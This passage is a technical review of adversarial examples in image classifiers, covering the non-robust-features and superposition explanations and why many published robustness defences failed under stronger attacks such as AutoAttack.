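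The group's other experiment used training images in which only non-robust features should predict the correct class. For each CIFAR-10 image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class and perturbed the image until an ordinary network put it in that class. They limited each perturbation to an L2 norm of 0.5, an average change of about two levels out of 255 per colour value. They then labelled each perturbed image with its target class and trained a new network from scratch on these images.

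In one version they chose each target at random. In the other, the target was always the next class in the list, so every training image labelled "bird" showed a car and every image labelled "cat" showed a bird. They also ran both versions, with an L2 budget of 3, on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad kinds of animal.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | Restricted ImageNet clean accuracy |
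|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The shifted-label result is more surprising. The new network gave the true class for 43.7% of clean CIFAR-10 test images and the shifted class for only 16.2%. A network that learned what people see in the training images would give every test image the shifted class, so it would call birds cats and have zero accuracy. The training images that showed birds were all labelled "cat", so the new network must have learned to recognise birds from the faint perturbations that had made the earlier network classify cars as birds.

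If those perturbations had exploited only quirks of the earlier network, the new network would have learned quirks that don't help with clean images. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network instead, the new network's accuracy on the true labels fell to 5.8%, and it predicted the shifted class 65.5% of the time.

This explanation also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on the same kind of images tend to find the same predictive patterns, even if they share no training images, so a perturbation that reverses a pattern for one network often reverses it for another. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on shifted-label images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. Five architectures are a small sample, but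 the result fits the explanation that shared features cause transfer.

### A trade-off between accuracy and robustness

If some predictive patterns are fragile, a network that stops using them may lose accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem in which this loss is unavoidable. One coordinate, $x_1$, equals the label $y = \pm 1$ with probability $p$, say 95%. Each of $d$ other coordinates equals $\eta y$ plus normal noise with standard deviation 1.

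Let $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d} = 0.03$. The sign of each weak coordinate gives the right class only 51% of the time, but the sign of their average is right 99.9% of the time because the noise mostly cancels. An attacker who moves every coordinate by $2\eta = 0.06$ changes the mean of the weak coordinates from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which makes the sign of their average wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

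Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid the trade-off. If its clean accuracy is $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%. The attack makes an input with a correct $x_1$ look exactly like a clean input from the opposite class with a wrong $x_1$. The classifier must give both the same answer, so it can be right about only one of them. Inputs with a correct $x_1$ make up 95% of attacked inputs, while those with a wrong $x_1$ make up only 5% of clean ones, so giving up one percentage point of clean accuracy gains at most 19 points of robust accuracy. More training data doesn't raise the limit, because it comes from the problem itself.

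*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attacker doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. The objection has some force, because after the attack the weak coordinates typically favour the opposite class by millions to one. The most accurate classifier is therefore right to change its answer if it assumes that nobody has tampered with the input. The trade-off exists only if the altered input still counts as a member of its original class. People do treat altered photographs this way, because they decide the label from what they can see.

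The toy model doesn't prove that such a trade-off is unavoidable for photographs. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured between classes are large enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues allow for this possibility, but point out that networks may still get their accuracy from fragile patterns. Adversarial training would then lower clean accuracy by stopping networks from using those patterns.

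### Why training favours weak patterns

These arguments don't explain why a network would learn faint patterns when visible ones also predict the label. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, ICLR 2025) presents a theory of how this can happen. The theory models an image as a set of patches. A few patches contain a strong feature $u$ of the image's class, such as a cat's ears, and many contain a weak feature $v$ of the same class, roughly as faint as the noise around it. The classifier is a two-layer convolutional network whose activation is proportional to the cube of its input when that input is small and positive.

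Early in training, the response of a filter with weights $w$ to the strong feature grows at a rate proportional to

$$\langle w,u\rangle^2 \sum_p \alpha_p^3,$$

where $\alpha_p$ is the strength of $u$ in patch $p$. The same formula holds for $v$, with its own strengths. If $u$ has strength 3 in two patches, its sum is 54. If $v$ has strength 1 in 1,000 patches, its sum is 1,000. Starting from equal responses, the filter's response to $v$ grows about 18 times as fast. Li and Li proved that under ordinary training the network mainly learns the weak features, and that an attacker can then change its answer by replacing them with those of another class.

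In this model, adversarial training makes the network learn $u$ instead of $v$, because a perturbation about as large as $v$ can cancel $v$ in every patch but only slightly weakens $u$. The proof assumes that weak features are numerous enough to outweigh the strong ones in these sums; otherwise the calculation could favour the strong features. Li and Li report experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN that support their account, though the model greatly simplifies photographs by giving each class only a few distinct features.

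### Adversarial examples without useful features

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the work of Ilyas's group, with the group's replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, but each reproduced the relabelling result with his own code.

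Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, then made adversarial examples that carry no useful features. He attacked a CIFAR-10 network $f$ while requiring ten other networks $f_i$ to keep giving the correct class $y$. For a target class $t$, the attack minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

At a budget of 8/255, this attack fooled $f$ on 98.6% of images, but only 0.8% of the perturbed images made a newly trained network choose the target class, compared with 52.1% for standard projected gradient descent. He also repeated the shifted-label experiment with his perturbations. The new network assigned 2.5% of clean test images to their true class and 75.9% to the shifted class, so it had learned the features that people see in the training images.

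Nakkiran also built a classification problem with no fragile patterns in the data. Each image is all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values from $-1$ to $1$, a linear classifier can resist any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Yet when he trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data and became fragile as it fitted the wrong labels.

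In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features or that the data are the only cause. They had claimed that fixing bugs won't be enough as long as networks also rely on fragile patterns that predict the label. They took Nakkiran's non-transferring examples as further evidence that useful features cause transfer. This reply is convincing, but it narrows the theory. Useful features explain many of the errors that standard attacks find, but other errors need another cause, such as overfitting or, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes, overlap between a network's internal features.

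Engstrom and colleagues also pointed out that networks trained on their shifted-label images rely more on the faint patterns than on the visible ones, but this doesn't hold for every attack. When Nakkiran made shifted-label images with standard projected gradient descent at 8/255, a network trained on them gave the true class for 23.7% of test images and the shifted class for 40.4%.

Other comments questioned what the relabelling experiment measures. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also add faint traces of robust features. To test this, he trained a linear classifier that used only ten provably robust features. Guessing gives 10% accuracy, and the classifier reached 23.5% when trained on the random-label images but only 6.8% when trained on the shifted-label ones. Robust features therefore explain part of the random-label result, but he found no such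 leakage in the shifted-label result.

Another comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), showed that the formal definition is too broad. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a function that counts as useful and non-robust. But if networks relied on such mixtures, the shifted-label experiment would have failed, because the perturbation would have flipped only the useless part and left the useful part attached to the wrong label.

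In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from unperturbed images with wrong labels. He trained a ResNet-18 briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and had it label the training images. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 images that the first one got wrong, using its wrong labels. The new network reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. In another experiment, a network trained on MNIST assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing, and a new network trained only on those pictures and labels classified 91% of real digits correctly.

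Wallace concluded that the wrong labels pass on information about the network that produced them, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, but argued that a new network can gain accuracy this way only if the first network uses features that predict real labels. Nakkiran's experiment supports their argument, because his labels also came from a trained network's mistakes but passed on almost nothing useful. However, Wallace's experiments show that a network can learn to classify clean images from wrong labels even when nobody has added features to the training images.

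### Features that depend on the learning task

Li and colleagues asked whether the faint patterns are useful outside supervised classification. They took images matched to an ordinary network, like those in the control for the robustified set, and trained new networks on them without labels. One method trains a network to match two altered copies of the same image, another to fill in hidden patches, and a third to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained when the same method was trained on the original images.

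This ratio, at its worst across the three methods and supervised training, was 0.307 for the non-robust CIFAR-10 images and 0.791 for the robustified ones. Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures with supervised training, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when they shared an architecture. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning rather than real features of the images.

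The experiment is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. Each non-robust image mostly looks like the random image it started from, which has nothing to do with its label. Learning to fill in patches or remove noise mainly rewards a network for representing visible content, so networks trained this way may not learn a faint pattern that does predict the label. The transfer results are more informative, because adversarial examples should also transfer between learning methods if every method picked up these patterns equally readily.

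### What people see in perturbations

People may partly recognize some of these patterns. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) took the perturbations averaged over 270 networks that had been so damaging in Menn's 2022 tests and amplified them to make them visible. Participants who saw only the averaged perturbation picked the original photograph's class from a list of 20 with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing.

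The averaged perturbations often looked like a negative of the object, such as the outline of a shark, which lowers the object's contrast when added to the photograph. In targeted attacks, features of the target class tended to appear instead. The part of the perturbation inside the object's outline, applied alone, cut the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%, while the part outside cut it to between 61% and 69%.

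Averaging keeps what the networks have in common and removes what is specific to each. When Menn and colleagues gave VGG-16 perturbations from a single other network, it recognised the original class only about 5% of the time. People may therefore recognise the patterns that many networks share, even though a perturbation for one network still looks like noise to them.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether such perturbations change what people report. They used ten networks, some with a layer that imitates blurring in the human eye, to build targeted perturbations. They showed the images to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

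In some trials neither option was correct, for example when an image of an aeroplane was perturbed towards "dog". People chose the targeted class more often than chance for all three groups of images: pets, vegetables, and snakes and spiders. In other trials the correct class was available, and people made more mistakes on adversarial images than on clean ones. A general loss of image quality doesn't fully explain this, because the same perturbations caused fewer mistakes when Elsayed and colleagues turned them upside down before adding them.

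The perturbations were visible, at 32/255 or 40/255 rather than the usual 8/255, and generally did not fool people with unlimited viewing time. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) later found that subtler perturbations also influence human judgements. Still, biasing people's choices is a much weaker effect than making an undefended network fail almost completely.

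Other researchers asked people to guess which label a network had given to an adversarial image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people reliably agreed with the network, even on images that look like television static. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to the limited choice of answers and to educated guesses from superficial cues such as colour. Its experiments found agreement close to chance after controlling for the choice of images, the answer options and the attack.

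## The explanation from features that share directions

A hidden layer may represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A feature is a property, such as fur or a wheel, that a direction in the layer represents. With more features than dimensions, these directions can't all be perpendicular, so a change in one feature slightly alters the values the network computes for others. Some researchers argue that superposition causes adversarial examples, because an attacker can make many slight alterations add up.

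### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores three features as vectors of length 1, each 120 degrees from the other two:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

An input with feature values $a_1, a_2, a_3$ produces the hidden vector $h = a_1w_1 + a_2w_2 + a_3w_3$. To read feature 1, the next layer takes the dot product of $h$ with $w_1$. Any two of these vectors have a dot product of $-1/2$, so the result is

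$$w_1^\top h = a_1 - \tfrac12 a_2 - \tfrac12 a_3.$$

The last two terms are interference. If only feature 2 is present, with a value of 1, the three readouts are $-0.5$, $1$ and $-0.5$. A ReLU removes the negative readouts and recovers the features exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both present, their readouts are both 0.5, half the true value. If all three are present, the hidden vector is zero, the same as for an empty input. This kind of storage works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

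An attacker can exploit the interference on purpose. Take a layer that stores 401 features in 200 dimensions, and suppose that one feature's vector has a dot product of $0.05$ or $-0.05$ with each of the other 400. If the attacker shifts every feature's value by 0.02 in whichever direction helps, the readout of the chosen feature rises by

$$0.02 + 400 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.42.$$

Only 0.02 of this comes from the feature itself. Random shifts of the same size would typically cause interference of about 0.02, so a network that ignores readouts below 0.3 would ignore the random shifts but treat the attacked feature as present.

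This is the dot-product argument with hidden features in place of pixels. As with pixels, the attacker's advantage depends on the norm. If the attacker has an L2 limit on the feature values, and the $n$ feature vectors are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the best attack moves a readout $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as far as it could without overlap. In this example, the factor is only about 1.4.

### Toy models

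Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements. Their model compresses $n$ feature values into $m$ dimensions and tries to reconstruct them:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. When features are usually present, the network stores only the $m$ most important ones, in directions at right angles to each other. As $S$ rises, it stores more features than it has dimensions and learns negative constants $b$ that suppress small amounts of interference.

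Elhage and colleagues then attacked these networks with perturbations of up to 10% of the average input length. Gradient attacks worked poorly on the sparsest inputs because most of the ReLUs were stuck at zero, so the group calculated the best attack on each feature directly from the weights. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data wouldn't necessarily remove this weakness, since superposition can be the best way to reduce average error even with unlimited data. The group hesitated to guess how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

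Gorton and Lewis argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They gave four lines of evidence, one theoretical and three experimental. The theoretical argument is that superposition could explain why perturbations look like noise, since an attack would change many features that are unrelated except that they overlap with the target. It could also explain why robust networks lose accuracy, since a network can represent fewer features without superposition.

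Two of the experiments used toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. In the first, Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how sparse the features were. They trained 30 networks and attacked each one by adding a little noise and then taking one gradient step. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. In these pairs, each feature makes the other's readout negative, which the ReLU sets to zero.

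Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, so this experiment can't fully separate the effect of overlap from other effects of sparse data. The second experiment helps check the result because it kept the sparsity the same and changed the training. Gorton and Lewis trained the networks on an equal mix of clean and adversarial inputs, and the number of features per dimension fell. In one comparison, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. But robust networks often resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

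Both groups calculated features per dimension as the sum of the squared weights divided by $m$. Critics have objected that multiplying a layer's weights by a constant can change this figure without changing a classifier's answers, so the measure can't be carried over to ordinary image classifiers. The objection doesn't apply to the toy model, because it uses the same matrix to store and read features, and rescaling that matrix would spoil the reconstruction.

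### Indirect evidence from image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis therefore used another measure in their last experiment. They took ResNet18s that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and trained sparse autoencoders on each network's activations. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations by combining a few directions at a time from a large dictionary. When using the same number of directions, the autoencoders had smaller errors on the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis interpreted this as a sign of less superposition, and said they could think of no other change that would lower the error.

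Adversarial training also shrinks a network's gradients, makes its loss more nearly linear and discourages it from using faint patterns. Any of these changes might make the activations simpler and easier to rebuild, whether or not overlap had caused the vulnerability. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that nobody has tested this measure for confounds.

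Attacking images with projected gradient descent also raised the average number of active dictionary directions at the last stage of the network from 126 to 351. If attacks work through interference, they should activate more directions, but an autoencoder may also need more directions to rebuild any unusual activation. A single gradient sign step, which also fools many undefended networks, raised the average only to 128.

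Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can have the opposite effect. They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured each direction's share $p_i$ of the total activation and calculated an effective number of features:

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

If ten directions share the activation equally, $F$ is 10, and it is lower if a few of them dominate. Adversarial training up to doubled $F$ on tasks with two classes and lowered it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. The number of features tended to fall in narrow networks and rise in wide ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number of effective features fell by up to half in early layers and rose by a factor of up to four in the deepest layers.

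These results contradict the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. They don't necessarily conflict with the ResNet18 result on ImageNet, because Bereska and colleagues found that harder tasks push networks towards fewer features, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. They also don't rule out interference as a cause of adversarial examples, because $F$ counts features without measuring how harmful their overlap is. A network could hold more features whose overlap does less harm.

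### A classifier with known feature directions

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could read the feature directions from the weights, so they didn't need autoencoders. The input has a block of numbers for each of $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input into $m$ dimensions, $h = W_e x$, and computes a score $w_c^\top h$ for each class $c$. Since the sums define the correct class, the group could check that an attack had changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

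For an attack from class $s$ to class $t$, the best perturbation under an L2 limit is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

The attack changes each input number in proportion to the dot product of that number's stored direction with $w_t - w_s$. If all the class directions are perpendicular and equally long, only the blocks for $s$ and $t$ change. If the directions overlap, blocks for other classes change too, which looks arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know the directions.

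Perturbations from projected gradient descent closely matched this formula. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. But this match is weak evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability, because in a linear network the formula gives the gradient of the difference between two scores. A gradient attack should therefore find that direction whether or not features overlap.

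The group's other tests are more informative. When $m = k$, the network stored the classes in perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With $m$ fixed, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes rose. When the group forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not affect that class's inputs.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Whether it is sufficient, however, depends on how the vectors are arranged. With the three vectors 120 degrees apart, the difference between the first two scores is $1.5(a_1 - a_2)$, so the class with the most evidence always has the highest score, even though the vectors overlap. When the overlaps are unequal, evidence for a third class can change which of the other two scores higher.

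The same experiments may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all the directions in a hidden layer together leaves their dot products unchanged, so two networks that differ only by such a rotation have the same best attacks. The group trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their features differently and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When inputs tended to occur in pairs, the rate was 33%. When co-occurrence linked all the classes in a ring, the arrangements were nearly identical and the rate was 98%. This fits the 2013 finding that networks trained on separate halves of MNIST share adversarial examples, since both halves would have much the same correlations.

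An independent replication posted in 2026 reproduced all three main results from the toy classifier: attacks match the formula, robustness falls as superposition increases, and attacks transfer better between networks with similar arrangements. It didn't cover the image models. Its figures for robust accuracy were often different from the original ones, but they followed the same trend:

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
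|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The replicators trained for longer. They also used random starting points and five restarts for each attack, which the original paper describes but the released code lacked. They found that attacks match the formula even when the features are perpendicular and the attacks fail, which confirms that the match isn't itself a sign of superposition. When space is limited, they also found, features that often occur together can collapse onto a shared direction, whereas the original paper reports that paired features become perpendicular.

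### The same test on vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether this carries over to photographs by training vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the perturbation pushed towards each class and correlated this with the overlaps between the class directions. They left out the original and target classes because including them would have inflated the correlation. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a layer of 2 dimensions and 0.16 with 10. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 at 20 dimensions to 0.34 at 100.

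The overlaps therefore help predict which other classes an attack affects, but they don't show why a tiny change in the pixels moves the hidden vector so far, which depends on all the earlier layers. Shi and colleagues also note that robust accuracy stayed low and roughly flat as the width of the narrow layer changed. If overlap between class directions were the main weakness, widening the layer should have made the networks much more robust. Overlap in earlier layers could still matter, but measuring it would require a way to find the features there.

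Transformers without the narrow layer showed a similar pattern. As the group increased weight decay, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the representation's variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that ordinary regularisation may inadvertently create adversarial vulnerability. However, the correlation describes the form of successful attacks, not how easily they succeed. In the 2013 experiments, heavier weight decay also made linear classifiers harder to fool.

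Another objection is that if narrow layers have more superposition, deep and narrow networks should be easier to attack than shallow and wide ones with similar accuracy and the same number of parameters. An earlier comparison found the opposite. Davies replied that he saw no reason to expect more superposition in the deeper network if both learn the same features with the same number of neurons. The critic answered that a narrow layer must hold more information per neuron if it carries the same information as a wide one. Neither argument settles the question, because layers of different widths may carry different information and the comparison didn't measure superposition.

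### Overlap and fragile patterns

The account based on non-robust features attributes the weakness to patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, even in a network that stores every feature separately. In the superposition account, the weakness comes from how the network stores features. A clearly visible feature can be hard to change directly but easy to corrupt through others that overlap with it, and the perturbation needn't contain anything that predicts the target class in real images. Nakkiran's adversarial examples fit the superposition account better, because they fooled one network, but a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the target class.

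Both accounts could apply to a single attack. The attacker controls pixels rather than hidden features, so interference helps the attacker only if small pixel changes can shift enough of the overlapping features. Faint patterns would be the easiest to shift, and overlap would spread the effect to features that people can see.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes another link, which is that adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, leaving fewer to share the space. He tested this in a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, multiplying the values of 30 features by 6 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tried. The ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

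The result shows that the two accounts are compatible, but the experiment's design made this outcome likely. Elimadi set the perturbation budget at 10% of the average input length, roughly five to seven times the largest value a weak feature can take in this experiment. An attacker could therefore overwrite any weak feature completely, and a network trained against that attacker would gain little by storing it. The network also had to reconstruct the inputs, not classify them, so the weak features did not predict a label, unlike non-robust features in photographs.

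## How robustness claims are tested and why many fail

Weak attacks have made many networks look more robust than they are. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later tests showed to be ineffective. The original attacks often failed because gradient masking left them without a usable gradient.

### Scaling up the logits

The simplest way to mask gradients is to multiply all of a network's logits by a large constant. Their order stays the same, so the network gives the same answer for every image, and every adversarial example still works. But the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can disappear. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write this gradient as

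$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i.$$

If the network is nearly certain of the correct class $y$, then $p_y$ is close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, and all the terms are tiny. For example, if the correct logit leads each of the others by 12, each wrong class has a probability of about six in a million. The gradient is small, but the gradient sign method uses only its signs, so the attack still works. If the logits are multiplied by 10, the lead becomes 120 and the wrong classes have probabilities of about $10^{-52}$. The number format that most networks use can't represent positive values below about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores these probabilities as zero. Every entry of the gradient is then zero too, and the attack doesn't change the image.

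Croce and Hein showed that the scale of a network's logits can weaken an attack, using a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had trained. At the original scale, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and 100 steps of projected gradient descent had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack much more effective. Even an improved version of projected gradient descent, using the cross-entropy loss on the original logits, left accuracy at 79.67%, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.30%. A combination of four attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported a similar figure, 43.17%, so they had not been misled.

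An early defence misled its inventors. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained one network with its logits divided by a large constant, then trained a second network the same way to match the first one's probabilities. They dropped the division when using the second network, so the inputs to its softmax were unusually large. On one network, the defence reduced the success rate of attacks from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed the protection to smaller gradients, which had shrunk by a factor of $10^{30}$. The small gradients did make the attacks fail, but the adversarial examples still existed.

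Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shrank the inputs to the softmax again and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The modified attack produced a chosen wrong class for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. In a longer paper the same year, Carlini and Wagner introduced attacks for three norms that always succeeded, with or without distillation. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) states that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant.

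### The defences of 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine were said to resist white-box attacks, but none had a proof. Seven masked their gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, while keeping to the perturbation budgets in the original papers.

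Some of these defences contain a step without a useful derivative. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few grey levels, a slight change in a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the derivative is zero. The attacker can run the defence normally to get its output, then replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step $g$ changes the image only slightly, it is often enough to treat it as doing nothing:

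$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

Other defences make random changes to the image or the network, so the gradient is different every time. The attacker averages it over many random draws. A third group passes the image through many rounds of computation before classifying it, and the gradient vanishes or explodes along the way. The attacker can limit the search to images that the extra computation leaves unchanged, and then skip that computation when taking the gradient.

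These attacks reduced the six broken defences to accuracies between 0% and 9%, not counting the adversarial training that some of them added. The partially broken defence still had 55% accuracy on MNIST. The two defences that did not mask gradients were adversarial training, which had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031, and a variant of it, which had 15% accuracy against perturbations of up to about half that size.

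Athalye and colleagues also list five results that suggest an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

- A single gradient step works better than many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradients works better than one with full access. The network of Atzmon and colleagues is an example, because an attack that used only its output scores reduced its accuracy to 47.99%, far below the 79.67% left by the cross-entropy attack.
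- An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation doesn't succeed on every image.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Readers can often check for these signs in a paper's own tables, but a defence that shows none of them may still be weak. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise inside the network. They concluded that the five signs don't catch every case of gradient masking, and objected to the growing habit of treating the list as a sufficient test. Well-behaved gradients also don't measure how robust a network is. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a small study of clothing images, Durgule (2026) found that adversarially trained networks had similar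 loss curves and gradient directions during an attack even when their robust accuracies differed substantially.

### Designing an attack for one defence

After 2018, researchers proposing defences tested them more carefully. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen defences, including new activation functions and output layers, from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most were no more robust than a baseline model.

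Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for their attacks. Many of the original papers had tested their defences with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it to the new defence. Tramèr and colleagues started with plain gradient descent and made it more complicated only when it failed. When a defence combined many parts, they identified and attacked the one or two that mattered. They also tried several ways of optimising the same loss, including some that don't use gradients.

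Another frequent mistake was to choose a loss that can be high even when the attack fails. For example, an attack might try to move an image's hidden features as far as possible from their starting point. The network may still correctly classify the image that moves them farthest, so even a perfect search could miss an adversarial example.

Many papers also claimed that their defence worked best together with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that such combinations were often less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak against the modified network. A fair test of a new architecture therefore has to compare it with an ordinary network that had the same adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the original tests had not shown that the thirteen defences work, but not that the ideas behind them are worthless.

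### AutoAttack

Designing a new attack for every defence takes time and skill, so Croce and Hein built a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning. AutoAttack has four parts:

- Auto-PGD is a version of projected gradient descent that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps twice as large as the budget and halves them when progress slows, returning each time to the best image found so far. The first part of AutoAttack runs it on the cross-entropy loss.
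- The second part runs Auto-PGD on a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, aiming at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, also aiming at nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's output scores, so masked gradients don't affect it.

In its untargeted form, the new loss for the second part is

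$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the three largest logits are 12, 2 and 0, and the first belongs to the correct class, the loss is $-10/12$. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes it $-100/120$, which is the same number, so scaling can no longer hide the gradient.

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as correctly classified only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 networks from recent papers. In all but one case it found a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. On its own, the attack that uses cross-entropy loss would have lowered 21 of the 49 figures, while the attack that uses the scale-independent loss would have lowered 45. Croce and Hein also tested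 nine networks or settings with random components, and AutoAttack lowered all nine figures, seven of them by more than 10 points.

These six CIFAR-10 networks differ mainly in how they were trained. All the attacks had a budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, as reported | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
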